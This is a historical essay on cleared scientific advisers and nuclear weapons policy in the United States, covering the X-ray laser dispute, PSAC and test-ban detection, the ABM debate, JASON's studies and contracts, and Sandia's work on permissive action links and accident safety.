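Underground tests had given Livermore some evidence of laser action, but the lab had nothing close to a weapon. In December 1983 Teller nevertheless wrote to Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, that the X-ray laser was entering its "engineering phase". A year later he wrote to Paul Nitze, a senior arms-control adviser, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, about a more advanced version. He said a single device "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based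 missile force, if the missiles rose into its field of view. Wood gave officials similar briefings.

Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons program, which included the laser, didn't oppose the research but thought these claims were badly wrong. He drafted a letter to Keyworth correcting the first claim and another to Nitze correcting the second, but the laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, would not let him send either. Woodruff resigned as head of the program in October 1985. The public learned about the dispute two years later through his complaint to the University of California. By then, physicists at Los Alamos had found that the instruments in some of the tests had probably exaggerated the laser's brightness. The government gave up the project in the early 1990s without producing a weapon.

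Teller could write directly to the president's advisers, as he had once worked through Strauss. Livermore had hundreds of millions of dollars and a new mission at stake, so its director was a poor judge of whether to correct the record. Physicists outside the weapons laboratories could not examine the test results because they were secret. Teller again had the advantages he and Strauss had in 1949, but this time no panel with the same clearances opposed him. Truman had received the GAC's written objections alongside McMahon's reply. Nitze and McFarlane received Teller's letters but not Woodruff's.

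The American Physical Society partly filled that gap. Its panel on beam weapons, under Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories, included scientists with clearances and had access to secret data. It published its findings in April 1987, after a long government security review. The panel compared the best existing devices with what it would take to destroy a missile in the first minutes of flight:

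| Beam weapon | What the panel thought it still needed |
|---|---|
| Chemical lasers using hydrogen or deuterium fluoride | At least 100 times more power, with a good-quality beam |
| Excimer lasers, which use short-lived gas molecules | At least 10,000 times more power |
| Atomic iodine lasers | At least 100,000 times more power |
| Neutral particle beams | About 100 times more voltage and a pulse rate to match |
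| X-ray lasers driven by a bomb | Proof of many of the basic physical ideas |

The panel concluded that even in the best circumstances it would take a decade or more of intensive research to learn whether such weapons could be effective and survive an attack. SDI officials called this too pessimistic. The panel hadn't studied interceptor rockets, which Teller and Wood were soon promoting in place of the laser, so its report didn't cover missile defense as a whole. But it showed that scientists could check secret claims in public once the government let them see the data and publish.

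Supporters of SDI argue that it put useful pressure on the Soviet Union even though its beam weapons did not work. They say Soviet leaders returned to the negotiating table because they feared an expensive technological race they could not win. Gorbachev cared enough about the program that, at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, he offered very deep cuts in nuclear weapons if Reagan would confine SDI to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the offer lapsed. SDI may therefore have prompted the largest Soviet offer of the Cold War, but it also prevented an agreement on it. Gorbachev later stopped insisting on limits to SDI, partly because Soviet physicists had told him it was safe to do so, and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles became possible in 1987.

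## Cleared but independent advisers: the President's Science Advisory Committee and JASON

Roy Woodruff could not correct Teller's claims about the X-ray laser because his employer controlled which letters he could send. A physicist with the same clearance and a university job would have been harder to stop.

The main case for advisers who are cleared but independent is that they can give officials an outside check on secret technical claims. Most outsiders can't see the data, and the people who see it every day usually work for the laboratory, service or company that made the claim. A professor who consults for a few weeks a year can read the data and say that a weapon won't work. If officials dislike the answer, the professor loses some fees and some interesting problems but keeps a salary that the Pentagon doesn't pay.

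Independence protects a cleared adviser's income, but officials still grant the clearance, choose the question and decide who reads the answer. The two best-known American groups of such advisers are the President's Science Advisory Committee, which had influence with the president for about a decade, and JASON, which has worked for defense agencies since 1960.

### Sputnik and the White House committee

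On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Eisenhower already had a science advisory committee within a mobilization agency, and he met its members eleven days after the launch. Its chairman, I. I. Rabi, who knew him from Columbia University, urged him to appoint a full-time science adviser. In November Eisenhower chose James Killian, the president of MIT, and moved the committee into the White House as PSAC.

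The committee's members, mostly physicists at first, came to Washington for a couple of days a month and set up panels on particular problems. Many had worked on the bomb or radar during the war, so weapons designers could not easily impress them with jargon. Killian could take their conclusions straight to the president, who no longer had to rely on Strauss for advice about testing.

Early in 1958 a government panel led by Hans Bethe concluded that a network of monitoring stations could detect most secret Soviet nuclear tests. In April PSAC advised that a halt to testing would, on balance, favor the United States, which was ahead in weapon design. Eisenhower then proposed to Nikita Khrushchev that experts from both sides work out how to police a ban.

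### Detecting tests, from Geneva to the 1963 treaty

Radioactive debris, sound waves and flashes of light reveal explosions in the air. Underground tests are harder to identify because earthquakes also shake the ground. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every seismograph should first move away from the source. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, pushing the ground in some directions and pulling it in others. But background noise hides the first movement if the signal is weak.

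The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. James Fisk of Bell Laboratories led the Western team and the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet one. The two teams agreed on a network of about 170 land stations and ten ships, which they thought could detect and identify most tests down to about five kilotons. Inspectors would visit the sites of suspicious events. On 22 August, Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year and negotiate a treaty.

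The estimate for underground tests rested mainly on a single American explosion of 1.7 kilotons in 1957. In October 1958 the United States fired several more underground shots, and their seismic signals were weaker than the experts had assumed. The Geneva network now looked reliable only down to about 20 kilotons. American diplomats presented the new data in January 1959. The Soviets considered the technical questions settled and suspected an excuse.

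Opponents of a test ban then found a way that a country could cheat on one. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a bomb exploded in a huge underground cavity might send out a seismic signal up to 300 times weaker than the same bomb packed tightly in rock. A tightly packed bomb crushes the rock around it, but in a large enough cavity the pressure on the walls is so much lower that the rock only flexes and springs back. Bethe wanted a test ban, but he checked the theory and found it correct. Late in 1959 he had to explain to Soviet scientists in Geneva how their government might use such cavities to hide tests from the United States, although he thought nobody would really dig them.

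Bethe confirmed a result that hurt his own side, which is good evidence of the kind of adviser he was. But neither he nor PSAC could say as physicists how much risk of cheating the country should accept. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and Khrushchev offered three. He believed American representatives had hinted that about three would be enough, but they denied it.

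That summer the negotiators set the problem aside. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could detect the other's tests without inspectors. The Senate approved it 80 to 19. Fallout declined sharply, but testing moved underground, and the United States exploded more devices in the three decades after the treaty than in the eighteen years before it.

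PSAC probably had its greatest effect in 1958, when it gave Eisenhower technical grounds to reject the AEC's advice. The committee is harder to credit with the treaty itself. Public fear of fallout and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave both leaders strong reasons to sign an agreement, and the treaty left out the kind of testing that the scientists had worked on most.

### The ABM dispute and the end of PSAC

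PSAC and its panels also doubted that anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) could protect American cities. In January 1967 President Johnson put the question to the current and former White House science advisers and heads of Pentagon research. None recommended a defense against a Soviet attack. That September, under pressure from Congress and the military, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced a smaller system, Sentinel, which he justified as protection against China.

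Bethe and Richard Garwin took the argument to the public. In an article in *Scientific American* in March 1968, they explained how an attacker could defeat such a system using fairly simple methods:

- Above the atmosphere there is no air to slow light objects down, so a balloon travels alongside a warhead and can look the same to radar.
- Clouds of thin metal wires reflect radar and can hide a warhead among them.
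- A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere strips electrons from the air, which can blind radars for minutes. The defender's own nuclear-armed interceptors would have a similar effect.
- An attacker can also aim at the radars, which are few, expensive and easy to damage.

They needed no secret data for any of this. Their clearances still mattered, because officials could not easily dismiss them as uninformed.

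Residents near Chicago, Boston and Seattle objected for a different reason. They didn't want nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs. In March 1969 President Nixon moved most of the planned sites away from the cities and renamed the system Safeguard, which would now mainly protect missile silos. Several former White House advisers testified against it in the Senate. When the deputy secretary of defense, David Packard, named the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky as an outside scientist he had consulted, Panofsky told the senators that he and Packard had met by chance at an airport.

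The opponents made mistakes too. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter accused some of them of miscalculating how many silos would survive a Soviet attack when they argued that the silos didn't need defending. A committee of the Operations Research Society of America largely agreed with him in 1971. His criticism did not make the case for defending cities any stronger.

In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on an amendment to stop Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew added a vote against the amendment. Nixon got his system, but the close vote made a large national missile defense look politically unlikely and gave him a reason to trade it away. American scientists had also argued privately to Soviet colleagues for several years that missile defenses should be limited, and the ABM Treaty of 1972 restricted each country to two sites. The United States finished only one Safeguard site, in North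 Dakota, which was fully operational for only a few months.

The dispute helped end PSAC. Nixon's staff saw its members as political opponents with access to the White House, especially after Garwin, a committee member, testified against a supersonic airliner that Nixon supported. In January 1973, after his reelection, Nixon accepted the resignations of all the members and abolished the White House science office.

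The public quarrels were one cause; another was that PSAC had been losing influence since the mid-1960s, as the Pentagon built up its own technical staff and the Vietnam War soured relations between Johnson and the universities. But Nixon's aides had a point about trust, since a president who expects an adviser to testify against him may stop asking for advice. Congress created a new White House science office in 1976, but later presidents' science committees have had much less to do with nuclear weapons.

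### How JASON works

JASON began as a way to recruit physicists too young to have worked on the Manhattan Project. Marvin Goldberger, Kenneth Watson and Keith Brueckner organized it, and Goldberger's wife, Mildred, suggested naming it after the hero of the Greek myth. It serves agencies rather than the president. Members need clearances for classified work, but they choose new members, so a sponsor cannot add a friendly expert. A 2026 federal notice puts the membership at about 70, according to HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*.

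An agency with a problem proposes a study to JASON and pays for it. Officials brief the members in the spring, and members choose which studies to join. They do most of the work over several weeks in the summer, usually in La Jolla, California, with further briefings from the people who run the program they are studying. A contractor pays them a daily consulting fee. According to Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026), the contractor also organizes four meetings a year, manages clearances up to those for the most restricted programs, and runs a secure building for secret material.

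The sponsor controls the finished report, even when it is unclassified, so a JASON member who tells a sponsor no often can't tell anyone else. The Department of Agriculture refused to release an unclassified study on estimating crop production because it considered the study part of its internal deliberations (Aftergood 2019, *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*). According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, gave a similar reason for withholding an unclassified 2016 report called "Counterspace", and added that the report contained information subject to arms export controls.

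### The sensor barrier

In 1966 McNamara was losing faith in the bombing of North Vietnam, which had not stopped troops and supplies from moving south along the Ho Chi Minh Trail through Laos. The idea of a barrier came from outside JASON. Correll, in *Igloo White*, traces it to Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who suggested a 160-mile line of mines and barbed wire in January 1966. Seymour Deitchman, a defense analyst, recalled in *An Insider's Account* that he and five JASON members worked out the basic scheme for an air-supported version in one afternoon at a girls' school.

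*Air-Supported Anti-Infiltration Barrier* (Deitchman, Fitch and colleagues, 1966) describes the plan, which the group developed that summer from military briefings. Aircraft would scatter small mines over a strip about 100 kilometers long and 5 wide, and drop microphones to detect the explosions. Crews in patrol planes would listen around the clock and call in cluster-bomb strikes. In a second zone, microphones along the roads would detect trucks. The group estimated that each month the system would need 20 million mines, 10,000 cluster bombs and 1,600 sensors, and possibly 25 million aspirin-sized noisemakers for people to step on. The system would cost about $800 million a year.

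They warned that the North Vietnamese would probably counter the first version of the barrier within months by sweeping mines, building shelters or fooling the sensors. They thought it was worth starting only if the United States kept improving it, and that even then it would be hard to tell whether it was working. They hoped that cutting the supply route would reduce the fighting and let the war taper off.

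McNamara announced a barrier in September 1967 (Brush 1996, *The Story Behind the McNamara Line*). Commanders never finished the ground section below the border between North and South Vietnam, but the Air Force placed some 20,000 sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos. Several of the scientists had wanted the barrier to replace the bombing of the North, but the military treated it as an addition and used the sensors to direct more bombing in Laos. The barrier did not stop traffic on the trail, and in the spring of 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks.

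Although JASON's technical warnings were sound, they did not restrain the people who used the design. The members had supplied a workable plan and their prestige, but they had no say over how the military used either.

### The study of nuclear weapons in Vietnam

Another Vietnam study began when Freeman Dyson heard a senior Pentagon official suggest that the United States could "toss in a nuke" now and then to unsettle the enemy. The Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today* reports that the remark appalled Dyson and three colleagues, who set out to examine the idea systematically.

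In *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, Dyson, Gomer and colleagues (1967) deliberately avoided moral judgments and asked whether the weapons would help win the war. The four men did about three months of work in total, using existing war games and targeting studies, and called their conclusions tentative.

They found that nuclear weapons would work well against bridges, airfields and missile sites, but that enemy troops moved in small groups under forest cover and were too hard to find. In one exercise, a reconnaissance plane made eight flights over military targets and detected none of them. Nuclear blasts would block trails by knocking down forests, but crews could reopen many of the trails in a month or two, and "a tree can only be blown down once". Replacing the existing bombing of North Vietnam with nuclear strikes would take about 3,000 weapons a year.

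The United States also had more to lose if the other side replied with nuclear weapons of its own. Its forces were crowded into 14 bases with about 70 target areas. About 100 ten-kiloton weapons, supplied by the Soviet Union or China and fired from just outside the bases, could essentially destroy America's ability to fight in Vietnam. In the long run, guerrillas elsewhere might acquire such weapons too. The four predicted that the political effects of using tactical nuclear weapons first would be "uniformly bad and could be catastrophic", as quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *Key Quotes from Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*.

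This was a shrewd way to argue with the Pentagon, which could easily have ignored a moral objection from four professors. But an argument from military usefulness depends on the circumstances. The professors argued against using nuclear weapons in a guerrilla war, but in the same pages they explained which targets suited such weapons and conceded that the weapons could defeat a Chinese army that fought in large formations.

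It is also unclear whether the study changed anything. In *U.S. Scientists Studied, Rejected Nukes in Vietnam*, Kucia reports that Dyson and his colleagues concluded that nuclear weapons would bring no military advantage that outweighed the political harm. But they started from that view, which they said experts and the public already widely held, and the study confirmed it. Early in 1968 General William Westmoreland began planning for possible nuclear use in Vietnam, and Johnson had the planning stopped, but he had plenty of reasons to do so without the study. A senator used the study in March 2003 to argue against first use of nuclear weapons (Congressional Record, 2003), but only because the Nautilus Institute, a research group in California, had just obtained its release.

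### The protests of 1972

In 1971 the Pentagon Papers, a leaked official history of the war, revealed JASON's part in the barrier. The next spring, demonstrators occupied the physics building at Columbia University, where several JASON members taught. In June, protesters in Paris stopped Murray Gell-Mann, who had co-written the barrier study, from lecturing at the Collège de France. Sidney Drell of Stanford faced similar protests in Europe. In December a group of radical scientists at Berkeley published a pamphlet, *Science Against the People*, that named members and described what was known of their work.

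The critics thought professors were lending the war technical skill and academic respectability, while secrecy kept their colleagues and students from judging the results. Some members replied that the Pentagon would get advice anyway, and that worse advisers would do more harm. Others pointed to their work on arms control, or said they had tried to shorten the war or limit the bombing. Several were willing to discuss Vietnam but refused to do so as a condition of giving a physics lecture.

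Secrecy greatly weakened the members' defense. The nuclear study's title and its authors' names had leaked soon after its distribution, and some people assumed it recommended using the weapons. In a commentary that the Nautilus Institute published after the study's release, Dyson complained that he had been unable to explain what was in it. He also wrote that some members saw the war as a technical problem, some thought winning was the best way to end it, and others wanted nothing to do with it. Henry Kendall, who had also co-written the barrier study, helped found the Union of Concerned Scientists in 1969 and became a leading critic of weapons policy from outside.

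### Test bans and plutonium

JASON had more visible influence on nuclear testing. The United States stopped testing in 1992, and by 1995 President Clinton had to decide what a comprehensive test ban should allow. Some Pentagon officials wanted an exemption for explosions of up to about 500 tons. The Energy Department asked a JASON group what such tests would contribute. Drell led the group, which included experienced designers from the weapons laboratories.

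The group reviewed the weapons the country planned to keep, their test histories and their known problems. It found that the United States could have high confidence in them without testing. Tests of about 500 tons, just large enough for designers to see fusion fuel start to boost the yield, would be useful, but mainly if they could continue indefinitely. The group saw little value in much smaller tests. Instead of testing, it recommended careful inspection, non-nuclear experiments and extra safety margins.

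On 11 August 1995 Clinton announced that he would seek a ban on tests of any yield. The study made it much harder to argue that small tests were technically necessary, partly because weapons designers had helped write it. But the laboratory directors also accepted the ban in return for an expensive program of computing and experiments, and many countries were pressing for a complete ban. The Senate rejected the resulting treaty in 1999, though the United States has continued to observe its moratorium on testing.

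The 2006 study dealt with plutonium pits, the cores of the fission bombs that set off hydrogen bombs. When a plutonium atom decays, it emits a helium nucleus and recoils, knocking thousands of neighboring atoms out of place. Nobody knew how long a pit could withstand this damage before the weapon's performance suffered, and planners had often assumed about 45 years. Los Alamos and Livermore tested old plutonium and made samples with extra plutonium-238, which decays much faster, so the samples accumulated decades of damage in a few years. JASON reviewed the laboratories' measurements and calculations for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that makes nuclear weapons.

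The JASON study concluded that most types of pit would last at least 100 years, and that the laboratories had clear ways to deal with the rest. This removed one of the main reasons for building a large new pit factory quickly. Congress had already balked at paying for one, so the study mainly reinforced its decision. The study's sponsor had wanted the factory, which makes this about as good a test of independence as JASON's record offers.

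### JASON's sponsors

JASON has already lost one sponsor by insisting on its right to choose its own members. Around the end of 2001, DARPA asked it to admit three people the agency had picked. The members refused, and in 2002 DARPA ended more than forty years of support. The Pentagon's research and engineering office took over the contract within months.

That office later commissioned JASON's January 2017 report on artificial intelligence. JASON was impressed by deep learning but warned that engineers had no good way to verify how neural networks would behave, which made the networks risky to use in weapons. It also treated artificial general intelligence as a minor, slow-moving part of the field that deserved only modest funding, and dismissed fears of an existential threat as out of step with real research. The warning about verification has held up much better than the forecast. Most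 of the members who wrote the report were not AI specialists, and a group that picks its own members can be slow to bring in people from a new field.

In March 2019 the Pentagon cancelled the competition for JASON's next support contract. A contracting officer told MITRE, the nonprofit that ran the program, that the Pentagon's research office now needed only one study, so a new contract "does not make economic sense" (Hilton (2019), in *Cancelation of Solicitation number HQ0034-19-R-0011*). But Aftergood explains that other agencies ordered their own studies through the same contract, so one office's decision could stop them all from doing so.

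Some observers weren't sure this mattered. A former intelligence official told Defense News that the only JASON study they had come across in over a decade of work "didn't really represent reality". One anecdote is weak evidence, but JASON's defenders have trouble rebutting it because so many JASON reports are secret.

The NNSA stepped in that April, announcing a short contract with MITRE that eventually ran from June 2019 to March 2021 and cost $12 million, according to Federal Compass' *Contract Award to MITRE Corporation for Program Management and Logistic Support*. Members of both parties protested to the Pentagon in May. In December Congress directed the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with JASON and asked for studies of electronic warfare and of options for replacing a nuclear warhead (Federation of American Scientists, 2019).

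The rescue created a possible conflict of interest. The Energy Department became JASON's largest funder, according to Levinson's *Pentagon's Advisory Group, JASON, Survives Another Competition*, while the NNSA was trying to restart large-scale pit production. The studies the NNSA bought included a new, classified one on plutonium aging, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year*. In a short public letter about that study, JASON urged the country to resume making pits as soon as possible. The agency wanted that advice, but JASON also criticized it for neglecting research on aging since 2006. Outsiders cannot read the full study, so they have to take its independence largely on trust.

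The Pentagon did hold another competition, and in January 2021 it limited bidding to nonprofits and federally funded research centers, according to SAM Daily (2021). MITRE submitted the only bid and won a contract worth up to $47 million. In May 2026 the Pentagon began looking for a successor to that contract, whose ordering period was due to end on 27 August. It planned to consider only federally funded centers and similar centers at universities, citing "the need for unbiased research" (G2Xchange, 2026). MITRE runs several such centers, so it could compete again. According to HigherGov, an order worth up to $7 million under the old contract pays MITRE to support JASON until 28 February 2027, about six months after that ordering period was due to end.

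## Making the weapons safer from inside: locks and accident protection

The engineers who made American nuclear weapons safer were much less independent than JASON's members. Most worked full time at the Sandia laboratory, and they believed in the program. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, recalls that they saw it as the moral equivalent of a war. Stevens was the first head of Sandia's nuclear safety department, according to PBS's *The Accident Report*.

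They argued that safety work would do some good whatever the government's policy. As long as the United States kept thousands of bombs on aircraft and missiles, some of them would burn, crash or fall into the wrong hands. Engineers could make a nuclear explosion less likely in those cases without winning an argument about whether the bombs should exist or getting Moscow's agreement. They could also test their work directly, for example by putting a part in a fire to see what happened.

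Safety competed with readiness, because every switch that could prevent an accident was also a part that might fail in war. Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, repeats the journalist Eric Schlosser's point that a nuclear state wants a weapon that always goes off when ordered and never at any other time.

Early bombs were visibly safe because crews kept the fissile core apart from the explosives until it was needed. In the late 1950s the military began to receive "sealed-pit" weapons, which held the core and explosives together. Documents in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) show that the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion a "negligible factor". Sandia's 1959 study was franker and described safety as "a matter of playing percentages".

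### Coded locks

In 1958 Fred Iklé, a sociologist at the RAND Corporation, led a secret study of how a bomb might go off by accident or because one person decided to set it off. His group recommended screening weapon handlers for mental illness, requiring two people for critical steps, and putting coded locks on the weapons.

Officials took up the locks mainly because they were worried about allies. The United States was putting nuclear weapons on the aircraft and missiles of other NATO countries. American law required it to keep custody of the weapons, but at some bases it had little real control over them. In December 1960 members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured Europe with Harold Agnew of Los Alamos as their scientific adviser. At one base Agnew saw German fighter-bombers loaded with American bombs and guarded by a single young American with a rifle. He asked the soldier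 what he would do if someone tried to take off in one of the planes, and learned that nobody had told him.

Earlier that year two Sandia engineers, Leon Smith and Don Cotter, had shown Agnew a switch that closed only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses. Their colleague Don Wilkes had invented it to prevent accidents. Missile warheads could carry sensors that kept them from arming until they detected flight. Demolition charges don't fly, so they needed some other distinctive signal. Agnew realized that if the United States kept the code, the same switch could stop an ally from using an American bomb.

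After reading the Joint Committee's report, President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies until there were plans for locks. According to the National Security Archive, officials feared "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One".

The military resisted the switch. The Joint Chiefs argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and some of the studies that followed in 1961 concluded that better guarding was enough. The services even objected to Sandia's name for it, "prescribed action link", and insisted on replacing "prescribed" with "permissive".

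In June 1962 Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which ordered locks for all American nuclear weapons sent or to be sent to NATO commands. He chose a broad option from a paper by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. The option covered American forces as well as allied ones, and included weapons in Britain and on carrier aircraft in European waters, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (2020). The AEC received an extra $23 million for the work. The following March, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the program top priority.

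A permissive action link (PAL) is a switch inside the weapon that blocks the electrical arming signals until someone enters the right code. A thief could still steal the bomb and its plutonium, but would have great trouble setting the bomb off. Crews had to unlock the first PALs on the ground. Later types accepted longer codes and let a pilot enter them from the cockpit. Some locked up after a few wrong guesses, and some used several codes, so that officials could release one group of weapons without releasing the rest. Designers also put the lock deeper inside the weapon, where it was harder to bypass.

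Sandia kept the locks separate from the switches that guard against accidents because the two have to operate at different times. Stevens explains that a lock should open soon after the order arrives, so that the weapon is ready, but a safety switch should close as late as possible, after the crew has irrevocably committed the weapon to its target.

The resentment lasted for years. Stevens remembers an Air Force officer being hostile to Carl Walske, a senior Pentagon official, over PALs. In 1968, the military denied the Livermore physicist Marvin Gustavson clearance to join a government committee's tour of NATO sites. People openly said this was because he kept arguing for more advanced controls.

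Kennedy's order did not cover missiles based in the United States. In the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), officials postponed a decision on locks for the Air Force's main land-based missile until they had a feasibility study. The Air Force later installed launch locks on it. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the codes to eight zeros and left them that way until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. If Blair was right, officers who thought the locks a nuisance had made them useless without altering the hardware.

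The Navy went longer without such locks on its submarine missiles. In 1990 a submarine crew needed an order to launch but still did not need a code from outside, according to *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990), an extract from their report to a House committee.

### The Goldsboro crash

On the night of 23–24 January 1961, a B-52 on airborne alert broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each. Three of the eight crew members died.

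Each bomb had a safing pin that a crewman was supposed to pull from the cockpit with a cord. The plane pulled the pins out as it twisted apart. One bomb then went through most of its normal attack sequence. Its generator started, its pressure switches worked, its parachute opened and its batteries came on. When it hit the ground, a crush switch in the nose sent the signal to fire. The bomb didn't explode, because one switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still set to "safe".

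Wellerstein quotes an internal film in which Sandia safety engineers said that some people could claim the bomb had worked exactly as designed. They also said that the same kind of switch had operated inadvertently in "some 30-some incidents" elsewhere. The switch needed only a 28-volt signal, ordinary aircraft power, so a stray wire in a crash could supply it.

The other bomb fell without its parachute and broke apart. Investigators found the indicator on its switch turned to "armed". The National Security Archive reports that the impact had turned the indicator but had also damaged the contacts, and that the bomb's high-voltage battery had never started, so this bomb was not close to a nuclear explosion. But it showed that a crash could move the kind of switch that had kept the first bomb from exploding. This makes it hard to accept either the Joint Chiefs' "negligible factor" or the common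 reassurance that the safety system simply worked.

In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised safety work at Sandia, reviewed the accident. He wrote that two of the bomb's four safety mechanisms were not effective in the air and a third failed during the fall. Bateman's *How the United States Narrowly Avoided "Nuclear Mishap"* quotes Jones's conclusion that the bomb "did not possess adequate safety for the airborne alert role".

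Sandia had already designed a modification that would have helped, and kits were on their way to the Air Force when the plane crashed. The Air Force then took this type of bomb off alert until crews had installed the kits. But it kept flying armed bombers around the clock until another B-52 crashed in Greenland in January 1968, seven years after Goldsboro (Arms Control Wonk, 2013).

### One in a million

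Before 1968 the military usually asked for weapons with less than a one-in-a-million chance of exploding by accident, but did not specify whether this meant per weapon, per year or per accident. Walske chaired the committee that handled nuclear matters between the Pentagon and the AEC. He saw that if the figure applied to each weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 would have about a one-in-a-hundred chance of an accidental nuclear explosion, which no politician would accept.

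In March 1968 he issued new standards. In normal storage and handling, the chance of a premature nuclear explosion must not exceed one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime. At that limit, the total risk for 10,000 warheads is about one in 100,000. In a fire, crash or other abnormal event, the limit is one in a million for each warhead exposed. If the explosives around the core go off at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must also be no more than one in a million.

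The accident limit applies separately to each weapon in an accident. Each one counts as an exposure, so Goldsboro counts as two. If *p* is the chance of a nuclear explosion per exposure, the chance of at least one explosion in *n* exposures is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose 100 weapons go through crashes and fires over several decades. If *p* is one in a million, the total chance is about one in 10,000. If *p* is one in a thousand, it is nearly one in ten. A record with no explosions would be unsurprising in either case, so it couldn't show that the weapons met the standard.

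By 1972 Sandia had developed a design intended to meet it. Engineers sealed the parts needed for detonation inside a region meant to keep out stray electricity. Electricity can reach them only through two switches called strong links, which stay open in severe accidents. One closes when it receives a complicated coded signal that a short circuit is very unlikely to produce. The other closes when it senses the right kind of flight. Tests suggested that each would fail in less than one accident in a thousand, and multiplying the two rates gives less than one in a million.

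That multiplication is valid only if the two links fail independently, and a hot enough fire could destroy both. The designers therefore added a weak link, a part that the weapon can't work without but that fails early in an accident. For example, a capacitor that fails at a lower temperature than the strong links will disable the bomb before a fire can destroy them.

Drell and colleagues call this system relatively simple and inexpensive. They also warn that nobody can physically confirm odds such as one in a million for every contingency.

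A bomb can also scatter plutonium without a nuclear explosion if its chemical explosives detonate. A less sensitive explosive makes this much rarer. By the panel's figures, an impact must reach at least 1,200 miles an hour to set it off, compared with about 100 for the conventional kind. But it has only about two-thirds of the energy per pound, so the warhead has to be heavier.

### Peurifoy's campaign

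Sandia's managers were slow to admit that the older weapons had a problem. In 1965 Tom Brumleve, an engineer at the laboratory's California branch, wrote a paper calling for reform, and Don Cotter had it withdrawn. Brumleve rewrote it two years later, but his department manager, Bob Peurifoy, refused to approve it for publication because reviewers thought the evidence did not support the conclusions.

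Peurifoy had by then taken up a similar idea, that safety switches should respond only to unique signals. In September 1973 he became Sandia's director of weapon development. By the end of the year he had reviewed the stockpile and decided that the bombs carried by aircraft were a serious risk. He and his superior, Glenn Fowler, proposed refitting the older bombs with strong and weak links.

Sandia's top managers heard the proposal in February 1974, and two vice presidents argued against it. They said a refit would suggest Sandia had been imperfect, new weapons would replace the old ones anyway, and the money would be better spent on research. Fowler and Peurifoy went to the AEC, where the general in charge of weapons listened but did nothing. That November, Fowler put their concerns in a formal letter. He recommended retiring or refitting seven types of weapon and replacing four others over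 the next ten years. Until then, he wanted the military to keep them on quick-reaction alert only where national security absolutely required it.

Cotter, who had carried the first PALs to Washington to demonstrate them, was now the Pentagon official responsible for nuclear weapons. Sandia invited him and the general to see parts that engineers had burned and crushed, including a charred circuit board. Fire can turn a board's insulation into a conductor, so current may flow where the designer never intended. Stevens says both men were reportedly angry. He was Peurifoy's ally and admits that others would tell the story differently. But the official response, which is well documented, was mostly more studies.

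The review of 1975 and 1976 found that nobody could calculate how unsafe the older weapons were in an accident. According to the National Security Archive's summary of a Sandia history, senior officials reasoned that because no weapon had yet exploded by accident, they could keep studying the problem and make gradual improvements as new weapons arrived. Sandia's specialists found this disturbing and identified four weapon types that needed urgent attention. In 1979 the Pentagon accepted their recommendations in principle.

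Peurifoy was most worried about the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried on alert at American bases. In September 1980 a B-52 loaded with these missiles caught fire in North Dakota and burned for about three hours, but a strong wind kept the flames away from the missiles. The SRAM-A remained on alert for almost ten more years.

Sandia's engineers kept giving the briefing with the burned board, and by 1990 about 5,000 people had seen it. In 1988 Peurifoy invited the council that oversaw nuclear weapons to visit Sandia, but nobody replied. That year a review led by Gordon Moe, a consultant to the Energy Department, concluded that the potential for an accident would stay "unacceptably high" until officials dealt with the issues. Sandia's president wrote to a senior Energy official in 1989 and got no answer.

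Senator John Glenn then came to New Mexico to help a colleague's reelection campaign, and heard Peurifoy speak during a tour of Sandia. Glenn asked whether the new energy secretary, James Watkins, knew about this, and offered to raise it with him. Moe soon got the chance to brief Watkins and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney, and wanted Peurifoy there. A Sandia executive refused to approve the trip, and the lab's president relented only after some argument.

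In May 1990 the *Washington Post* reported that the Pentagon was keeping the SRAM-A on alert despite the weapons laboratories' concerns. On 8 June Cheney announced that the missiles would come off the alert bombers. Walske had issued his standards 22 years earlier, and Fowler had written his letter more than 15 years earlier.

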